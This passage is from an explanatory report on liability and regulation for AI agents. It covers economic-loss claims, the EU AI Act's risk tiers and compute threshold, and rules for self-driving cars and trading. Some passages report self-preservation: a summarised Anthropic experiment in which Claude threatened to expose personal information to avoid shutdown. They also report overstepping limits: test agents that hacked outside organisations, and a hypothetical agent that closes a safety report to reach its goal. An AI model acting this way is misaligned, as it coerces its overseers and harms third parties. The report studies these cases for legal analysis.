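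*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a speech in which the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Under the new product directive, the manufacturer of a defective agent will also have to pay if the agent injures somebody. Her better argument is that a new law should also cover testing and development. The product directive applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service. It would probably not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed under it anyway.

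### A loss of €200,000

A small firm sells Christmas hampers online from the ground floor of the letting company's building. The letting agent is arranging broadband for the flats above and cancels the hamper firm's connection by mistake. The firm is offline for the 20 busiest days of its year and loses €10,000 of profit a day, or €200,000 in total. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, because nothing is broken, nobody is hurt and no data is lost.

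The result depends on the legal route and the country. The table assumes that the firm's internet provider pays €10 for each day without service.

| Route | What the firm recovers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Nothing | Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes pure economic loss |
| Negligence in England | Almost certainly nothing | The letting company had not taken on any responsibility for the firm's finances |
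| General liability for fault in Germany | Probably nothing | The main rule protects health, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such |
| General liability for fault in France | Up to €200,000 | The law covers financial loss if the firm proves fault and a direct link |
| Contract with its internet provider | €200 | The contract sets the compensation |

English judges adopted this position long before AI. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal ruined in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 of profit it would have made on four more batches while the power was off. The judges were concerned that a single careless act could otherwise lead to endless claims.

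The hamper firm's claim would have failed in England even if a clerk had cancelled the connection, so its failure has nothing to do with the agent's autonomy. If the agent had instead cut off the electricity and spoiled €15,000 of food, the firm could claim in negligence for the food and the lost profit on it. It still could not claim under the EU directive, which excludes damage to property used only for business.

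The AI Liability Directive would not have changed much either. It left each country to decide which losses to compensate, so it might have made the French claim easier to prove but would not have created a German one. Legislators who want to help firms like this one have to change the rule on financial loss, either for agents alone or for everyone. The case for changing it is stronger with agents, because one faulty model could cancel connections across a country on the same day. But such a failure would also make the endless claims that worried the judges in *Spartan Steel* much more likely.

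A customer of the software firm can also sue under its contract. If the hamper firm itself had subscribed to the agent for €500 a month, and the contract capped the supplier's liability at one year's fees, it could recover at most €6,000, or 3% of its loss. An English court could disregard the cap if it was unreasonable, but businesses often find such caps hard to challenge. The Future of Life Institute complains that AI developers use contracts in the same way to push liability onto small companies that cannot test or repair the model.

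### Herbosch and Weil

Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks existing law needs only targeted refinements. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his article, which criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. He finds distinctive liability problems only with complex systems and those that generate benefits for third parties. He compares the difficulty of proving causation to one that courts already deal with in medical malpractice, where a patient might have got worse even with proper treatment.

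He also proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturer is liable for such a defect, such as a crack in one bottle from a batch, even if it took all possible care. A model trained on incorrect gas safety rules would fit this category well. But the letting agent might have learned from accurate data and still closed the safety report to reach its goal. The neighbour would then have to argue that the agent's design was defective, usually by showing that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one. She could show this against the software firm, which could have blocked the agent's access to safety reports, but less easily against the AI developer.

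Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees larger gaps. Stanciuc quotes him warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The computer crime cases support him on criminal liability. In civil law, his point applies best to careful defendants. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued that negligence is too narrow because courts look for a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and rarely ask whether it should have released the system at all. He proposed strict liability for the distinctive dangers of advanced AI, as the law already imposes for blasting with explosives.

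Weil also pointed out that, under any standard of care, the prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer too little reason to prevent accidents that would cause more damage than it can pay for. He suggested compulsory insurance, and larger punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. This is a serious objection to the administration's reliance on lawsuits, because a bankrupt company cannot fully compensate the people it harmed.

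Herbosch's view is more convincing for the injured neighbour, who can win against the letting company under ordinary rules. But where everyone took reasonable care, the victim gets nothing without vicarious liability, which makes Weil's view more convincing. Strict liability for AI developers could fill that gap, but courts or legislatures could instead treat the agent like an employee in claims for damages, as suggested earlier for hacking. The user, who can often limit what the agent is allowed to do, would then pay.

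### Changing the standard, the defendant or the defences

Legislators have mostly focused on developers. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems nationally. California's AB 316, the 2025 law that bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, is already in force.

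| | Standard | Defendant | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Liability even with reasonable care | The developer | Having taken reasonable care no longer helps |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Product liability for all AI systems | The developer, and sometimes whoever uses the system | Contracts cannot unreasonably limit liability |
| AB 316 (in force) | No change | No change | Defendants cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
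| UKJT statement (not binding) | No change | No change | No change |

AB 316 would have barred Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, but that argument failed anyway. Under AB 316, the letting company's lawyer could no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but could still argue that nobody could have expected what happened. The law is useful mainly because it stops companies from wasting time on the first argument, which is the weaker one. The UKJT statement changes no rules, but it may influence how English judges apply the existing ones, since they have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

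The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would change more, making developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. The bill defines "deployer" to include anyone who uses the system, such as the letting company. A deployer would be treated as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though it could then try to recover the money from the developer. This protects victims at the expense of small users, who may have had no way to discover the defect.

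Its definition of AI is so wide that it could cover a spreadsheet formula that recommends a rent. This would be a serious fault in a rule that required licences or safety tests. It matters less in a liability rule, because the maker of a harmless spreadsheet never has to pay damages, and somebody injured by a faulty formula deserves compensation as much as somebody injured by a faulty agent.

Legislators can decide separately whether liability covers financial loss. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes another Senate draft that has similar rules for developers and includes financial harm in its definition of harm. Under that draft, an American firm in the hamper seller's position might recover financial losses from a developer that it normally couldn't recover under American product liability law. The firm would still have to establish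 one of the draft's grounds of liability, such as negligence or a defective design.

The CLAIM Act would help the injured neighbour most with her weakest claim, the one against the AI developer, because she would not have to identify a mistake in training. It could also be unfair to a developer whose model went wrong only because the letting company gave it access to safety reports. Courts could deal with this by ordering compensation for the neighbour first and then dividing the cost between the companies according to fault.

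## The EU AI Act, from a neutral definition to model thresholds

Liability rules mostly apply after someone is harmed. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, instead sets duties that companies must meet before and while they supply or use AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 as a largely technology-neutral law about uses of AI. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and the strictest rules depend on how powerful a model is.

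### The definition and the levels of risk

The Act's neutral definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), depends mainly on whether the system infers how to generate its outputs. The preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after release, so one that never changes can qualify. The definition covers the letting agent, whose model works out each next step. It would not cover a simple formula the manager wrote to reject anyone whose income is less than three times the rent.

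Both sides in the negotiations could appeal to neutrality. The European Parliament wanted one definition that would also fit future systems, while national governments and much of the industry preferred a narrower one based on machine learning. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the broad definition violated neutrality because it covered systems that lacked the opacity of machine learning. A narrower definition would have treated simple AI like ordinary software, but also favoured some kinds of AI over others.

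The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation.
- High risk. This level covers safety components of regulated products, and listed uses in areas such as recruitment, education and essential services. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply here.
- Limited risk. Companies must meet transparency duties, such as making clear that a chatbot is not a person.
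- Minimal risk. Most other AI has almost no duties under the Act.

A system's risk level depends mainly on its intended purpose, regardless of the technique behind it. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that recommends films is not, even if both use the same model.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

This approach works only if somebody knows what the system is for. The developer of a large language model may have thousands of business customers, each of which can use the model for something different. The 2021 proposal had no rules for such models, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made the omission obvious. If all the duties had fallen on companies building products, each would have had to deal with faults in a model it had not trained. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some safeguards, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training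 data, work better when built into the model than when added to every product that uses it.

In 2023 the negotiators moved towards two tiers of model rules, with extra duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They argued that the Act was meant to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", so two tiers would breach its neutrality. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, made a similar objection.

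The three governments were right that the model rules were not neutral, because a duty triggered by a model's power can apply before anyone has used the model for anything dangerous. But their alternative would have left the developer, which knows most about the model, with few enforceable duties. France and Germany also had commercial reasons to object, because their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha were developing such models.

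The negotiators kept both tiers in December 2023. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

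### High-impact capabilities

A model is in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception.

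The two tests can give different results as models improve. The definition is relative, so it becomes harder to meet as the best models get better, whereas the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may still exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP even though many newer models are far better. Developers who find more efficient training methods may also build a very capable model that falls below the threshold.

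For this second case, the Commission can designate a smaller model itself. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the model's measured capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can access
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
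- the number of registered end users

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This is close to a capability-specific rule, but autonomy and tool use don't trigger any duties until the Commission designates a particular model.

### A larger model and a more capable agent

Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

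training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to adjust the parameters. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in the formula.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
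|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Calculation | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) |
| Training computation | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Above 10²⁵? | Yes | No |

The smaller model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data before release also counts towards the total, but the computation that customers use to run the model does not.

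Suppose a company asks the larger model to repair its booking software, and the model writes one reply of 2,000 tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the reply needs 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Another company puts the smaller model in an agent that can edit the software, run tests and try again. The agent makes 20 attempts of 50,000 tokens each and uses 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost 90 times as much.

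The larger model's single reply might be right 60% of the time, and each of the agent's 20 attempts only 20% of the time. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is then 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the agent succeeds in about 99% of cases if the tests reliably recognise a correct repair. The real figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The agent can also install the repair, while the larger model has no tools and can only describe it.

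The larger model would probably regain its lead with the same tools and time. Training computation is therefore a reasonable rough measure of a model's potential, but not of what an agent can do. That also depends on choices the deployer and user make later. The main advantage of a computation threshold is that a developer can calculate the computation before training ends, whereas capability tests come later and are easier to dispute.

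The rules address agents more directly once a model is in the upper tier. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code says developers should test a model with tools and as part of larger systems, and look for unexpected abilities. The developer of the smaller model doesn't have to do any of this unless the Commission designates the model as upper-tier.

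### Whether tenant screening is high-risk

Suppose the letting company's flats are in the EU and the high-risk rules already apply. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III does not mention private tenant screening. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the annex's point on essential services has four entries. One covers public authorities that decide who is eligible for benefits, so it could apply to housing assistance but not to a private landlord. Another covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The other two concern insurance and emergency services.

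The creditworthiness entry probably covers some tenant screening. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines count housing as an essential service, along with electricity, water and bank accounts. The letting agent is probably high-risk if it uses credit reports and payslips to judge whether applicants can pay the rent, but probably not if it only compares moving dates and preferences about pets. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, so an agent that scores applicants cannot use the exemption.

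The software firm could not apply the strict rules to the credit check alone. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* takes the draft guidelines to mean that one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk. This makes sense for an agent, because information from a credit report can influence its later emails, rankings and contracts.

If the aim is fair access to housing, however, the list is too narrow. An applicant whom an AI agent rejects because of her surname needs as much protection as one rejected because of her debts. Discrimination law and Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect the first applicant, but the AI Act might never require the software firm to test for that bias.

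The firm might try to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding tenant screening in its terms of service. Under the draft guidelines, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, the supplier of a general-purpose system must exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, so it would be unlikely to protect a firm that advertised "fully automated lettings".

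If the firm had excluded screening and the manager used the agent for it anyway, the letting company could become the "provider" of a high-risk system, with the duties of a software supplier. A 2026 amendment normally requires the original supplier to help by sharing documents and known faults and giving access for testing. But the supplier need not help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. A small letting company that ignored this warning could face the hardest duties without the information it needs to meet them.

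### Who owes which duty

If the software firm sells the agent for screening tenants, the main duties are as follows, using the Act's terms for the roles.

| Company | Role in the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform the software firm; test for and reduce systemic risks if the model is in the upper tier |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, make logging and human oversight possible, meet standards of accuracy and security, and check compliance before sale |
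| Letting company | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent, keep logs, inform applicants and assess the effect on their fundamental rights |
| Credit agency | Provider or deployer of its own scoring system | The corresponding high-risk duties, if its scoring uses AI |

Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the letting company's duties are too light, because the company chooses the agent's tools and permissions and so may have the most control over it. The Act requires the company to monitor the agent and keep logs, but it doesn't specifically require a spending limit or forbid giving the agent access to every email account. The software firm could put such limits in its instructions, which the company would then have to follow.

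Two other rules already apply even if the agent is not high-risk. The software firm must design it so that applicants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's economic situation if the effect is to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. For example, an agent might learn to press homeless applicants into contracts they cannot afford. Nobody would have to prove that the company intended this.

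### An agent whose behaviour shifts

The high-risk duties are hardest to apply when an agent changes during use. Suppose the letting agent notes in its memory that applicants who reply within an hour usually sign contracts. Although nobody changes the model or gives the agent a new instruction, it gradually gives fast replies more weight and offers fewer viewings to people who work at night. In January it invites 40% of night workers and 42% of other applicants to viewings, but by June the figures are 20% and 45%.

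Article 14 requires the firm to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its decisions and stop it. The measures must suit the system's level of autonomy, and a person does not have to approve every step. Reading the log after the last flat is taken, as the manager does, would not be enough. But someone who reviewed ten applications a day might not notice the change either, because each rejection could look reasonable. The company would have to compare results for different groups over time, and the firm would have to make those comparisons possible.

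Under Article 9, the software firm must also identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. It could say that nobody expected reply times to matter. As with the accidents in *Hughes* and *Doughty*, whether the risk was foreseeable depends on how broadly a court or regulator describes it. The firm could foresee that an agent might start to rely on a trait that disadvantages some applicants, even if it could not predict which trait. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's less optimistic view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works.

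The duty continues after the sale, and the firm must take account of monitoring data. If one customer reports the problem with night workers, the risk becomes known and the firm has to consider it for its other customers. This helps later applicants more than the first ones. Article 9 also covers only risks that better design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. The firm could reduce this one by clearing the agent's memory between applicants, so the limit would not excuse the firm.

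The agent in June may also no longer be the system that the firm checked before selling it. The firm does not need a new assessment for changes it planned for in the original one, but an unplanned change that affects compliance can be a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. The rule seems to be written for changes that somebody decides to make, whereas an agent can accumulate many small changes that nobody notices.

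Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose changes nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This does not rule out every agent with a memory, because the software firm could record each change to the memory, test the agent regularly and restore an earlier version if the agent's results shifted. Nannini and colleagues also want limits on an agent's permissions to be enforced outside the model. A payment system that refuses large transfers still blocks them if the agent's reasoning changes, whereas the agent might stop following an instruction not to make them.

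### Two views of the Act's coverage

Nannini and colleagues think that the Act's general framework can deal with agents, although companies need much more detailed technical advice. They recommend that suppliers begin by listing every action an agent can take outside the model, along with the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The letting agent's list would include its emails, payments, credit reports and contracts. Under this approach, the Act's definition can stay neutral while the software firm works out its duties from what the agent can do.

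Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is ill-suited to agents because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. High-risk systems must be accurate, for example, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so no single answer is correct. The Act's robustness requirement should help with changing conditions, but it mostly describes technical faults and solutions such as backups, which would not stop an agent that works without faults but pursues its goal harmfully.

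They illustrate the problem with an Anthropic experiment in a simulated company. Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industry, and read in the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless the managers cancelled the plan. A backup system would not have helped, because nothing had malfunctioned.

The two papers disagree more about how a good law should respond to agents' behaviour than about the behaviour itself. If an untraceable agent cannot comply, Nannini and colleagues can reasonably regard the Act as working, because it keeps that agent out of high-risk uses. But agents outside the high-risk list never have to meet the high-risk requirements, so this conclusion does not help with them. Gardhouse and colleagues are more persuasive about these agents, and about risks that depend on the permissions a user grants.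 Their criticism of accuracy is weaker for the letting agent, because the firm can at least test whether the agent reads payslips correctly and treats similar applicants alike.

### The timetable and the missing standards

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in mid-2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, sets out the timetable.

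| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, and enforcement of the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
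| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the code of practice for models gives the same presumption, but the European Parliament's page states that only official standards can. Following the code is still a recognised way to demonstrate compliance.

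Guidance on agents is more limited. The Commission confirms on its page about agents that the existing definitions cover them, but calls its views "only preliminary". The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models, has also sought outside help with evaluating agents' safety. The Commission describes its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* as a draft, with comments open until 23 July 2026. The software firm therefore has some time to prepare, but few settled rules to work from.

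### Models that escape before release

The AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

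These incidents are legally difficult because they happened during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports the Commission's statement that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of large-scale training until retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market, and that there is no clear consensus about models still in testing.

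The Act's text supports both positions. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", sale or use, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had intended its test to stay offline. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the model rules better, since an agent can damage another company's servers before anyone has sold it. If the courts prefer Gori's reading, the gap will be in what conduct the Act covers, and lowering the compute threshold would not close it.

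The AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, but these remedies are little use against a model that nobody outside the company can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers could also say they had shut one model down and were using another. He suggested that regulators might require limits on internet access until a developer had fixed the safety problem. During testing, such an order would be far more useful than a recall.

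### Durability

An academic study of nine policy documents about the Act concludes that its departures from neutrality made it more durable. The broad definition can cover new techniques, but a law based only on specific uses would have been badly outdated once general-purpose models spread, so naming that kind of technology widened the law's coverage. The study's evidence is about what the Act covers, and it will take years of enforcement to learn whether the model rules reduce harm.

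The study also finds that the Act's flexibility makes it less democratic. The Commission can change the compute threshold and some other provisions through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or national governments object. This is quicker than passing a new law but allows less public debate, which is what Ohm feared from neutral laws. Much of the technical detail also depends on standards bodies in which industry has considerable influence.

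The Commission can use its power to amend to correct the list of high-risk uses, adding uses within the existing areas if their risks are comparable to those already listed. Private tenant screening would fit within essential services, so the Commission could cover an agent that ranks applicants without checking their credit. It could not create a new area covering every agent that spends money or acts without approval. The EU would have to amend the Act through the ordinary legislative process to do that.

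## Rules written for self-driving cars and automated trading

The AI Act has no general rules for systems that spend money or act without a person approving each step. Lawmakers have written rules for such systems in two narrower fields, self-driving cars and automated trading.

### Levels of driving automation

Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver, who must hold a licence, stay sober, obey signals and stop for the police. A driverless car can run a red light, but there is no driver to fine or disqualify. Lawmakers therefore had to decide when the person in the seat stops being the driver. They often start from a six-level scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

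| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road, ready to step in at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Need not take over, or even be there |
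| 5 | Drives itself wherever a human could | Nothing |

The most important legal boundary is between levels 2 and 3, because from level 3 the person may stop watching the road. California defines an autonomous vehicle as one that meets level 3, 4 or 5 of SAE's 2021 standard "as may be revised", according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). This wording keeps the definition up to date, but it also lets SAE, a private body, influence the scope of a state law. A manufacturer can try to stay outside the definition by telling drivers to keep watching the road, even if they rarely have to do anything.

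### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses its own self-driving test instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes the test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and the feature can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A feature can meet the "legally" requirement even if there is a low risk that the vehicle will commit traffic offences.

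The government applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city streets. It must also publish safety principles that aim to ensure authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Reed and colleagues suggested a similar human benchmark for AI agents.

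Some features can drive for only part of a journey, so the car must carry someone able to drive, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light, but must still make sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts. If the car signals the user-in-charge to take over, they become responsible for the driving again after a set period. If a feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

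Responsibility for how the car drives moves to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. This company must show that it has the money and competence for the role. If the car speeds, regulators can order the company to correct the fault, fine it, or suspend the car's authorisation, but a court does not convict it of speeding as it would a driver. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false safety information.

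Under an earlier statute, from 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to find a careless human decision, as the letting company's neighbour had to in negligence. Ministers planned to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

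### Traffic tickets in California

California has much more experience, because it has allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2018. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), San Francisco's police were unsure whether they could cite a driverless car for a moving violation, such as running a red light, and who would receive the citation. State law did define the operator of a car with nobody in the driver's seat as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". In a robotaxi, that could be the company or, arguably, the passenger who presses a button to start the ride.

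Parking tickets caused no such difficulty, because the car's registered owner is responsible for them. San Francisco gave Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 each (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). The fines did not stop the illegal parking. Waymo received almost as many tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, though it may have had more cars on the road.

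An early draft of the bill AB 1777 would have treated moving violations the same way. Police would have cited the manufacturer whenever the car was driving itself, even with a person in the driver's seat, and the manufacturer would have had 60 days after a conviction to fix the fault. But the committee could not say how licence points would apply. A human driver who collects too many points loses their licence. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, so a fleet counted as one driver would soon reach any limit designed for a person, even if it drove very well. A fair limit would have to be based on violations per mile.

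The law that the governor signed in September 2024 avoided the problem by replacing citations with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Police have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might injure someone.

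The notice carries no set fine. *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets* (2024), from the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, says the notice is meant to give the DMV information for adjusting permits when problems recur. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies driverless-car safety, told ABC7 News for *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". He thought that what happened after a notice mattered more, and the parking tickets support his view.

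A weakness of this system is that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV depends on manufacturers to report their own violations. A manufacturer that doesn't report a notice could lose its permit, but only if the DMV learns about the notice some other way.

### Permits and the freeway order

Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit, which made it reluctant to act on smaller problems. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the example of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV had no formal power to reduce Cruise's fleet, so it got the company to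 halve it voluntarily.

In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. California's DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained the permit, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

Regulations from April 2026 let the DMV limit how many self-driving cars operate, and when, where, on what kinds of road and in what weather they drive. Manufacturers must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a human driver before they can test it without one. They must report crashes and any time a car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to move it. Previously, the DMV learned of many such stoppages only from social media and the news.

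On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways. Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in other states too.

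Waymo's cars had already entered construction zones in May. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 30 July that they would be back on Bay Area freeways within days, with software updated to handle roadworks better. The DMV's spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the new incidents came after those corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

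Waymo says the construction-zone incident in November caused no injuries or collisions, and that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A car can be safer than a human on average and still be dangerous around roadworkers. The DMV could restrict the service on one kind of road, so it did not have to end a city service that may well prevent injuries. It also did not need to prove that anyone at Waymo had acted carelessly or with intent.

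### Trading rules in the EU and the United States

Financial regulators oversee many more programs than the DMV has cars to approve, and firms change those programs often. The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018, therefore regulates the firms that use trading programs rather than requiring approval of each program. It covers trading in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity "with limited or no human intervention". This capability-specific test applies equally to a fixed formula and a language model.

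Article 17 requires firms to control the risks of such trading and to notify their own regulator and the regulator of each market they trade on. Regulators can then ask for details of the firm's strategies, limits and tests. Technical standards set out what the controls must include:

- Testing. The firm must test a program before using it and after any substantial change, away from the live market. It must then introduce the program gradually, within preset limits.
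- Limits. The firm's systems must block orders above a set price, value or size. They must also count how often a strategy repeats and switch it off after a set number of times, until a designated employee restarts it.
- Monitoring. Staff must watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- Cancellation. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders on every market immediately.

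A firm that buys its trading software from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements.

The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, is closer to technology-neutral. It covers every broker with direct access to an exchange, whether a person or a program chose the order. The broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that look erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

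### Knight Capital and Citigroup

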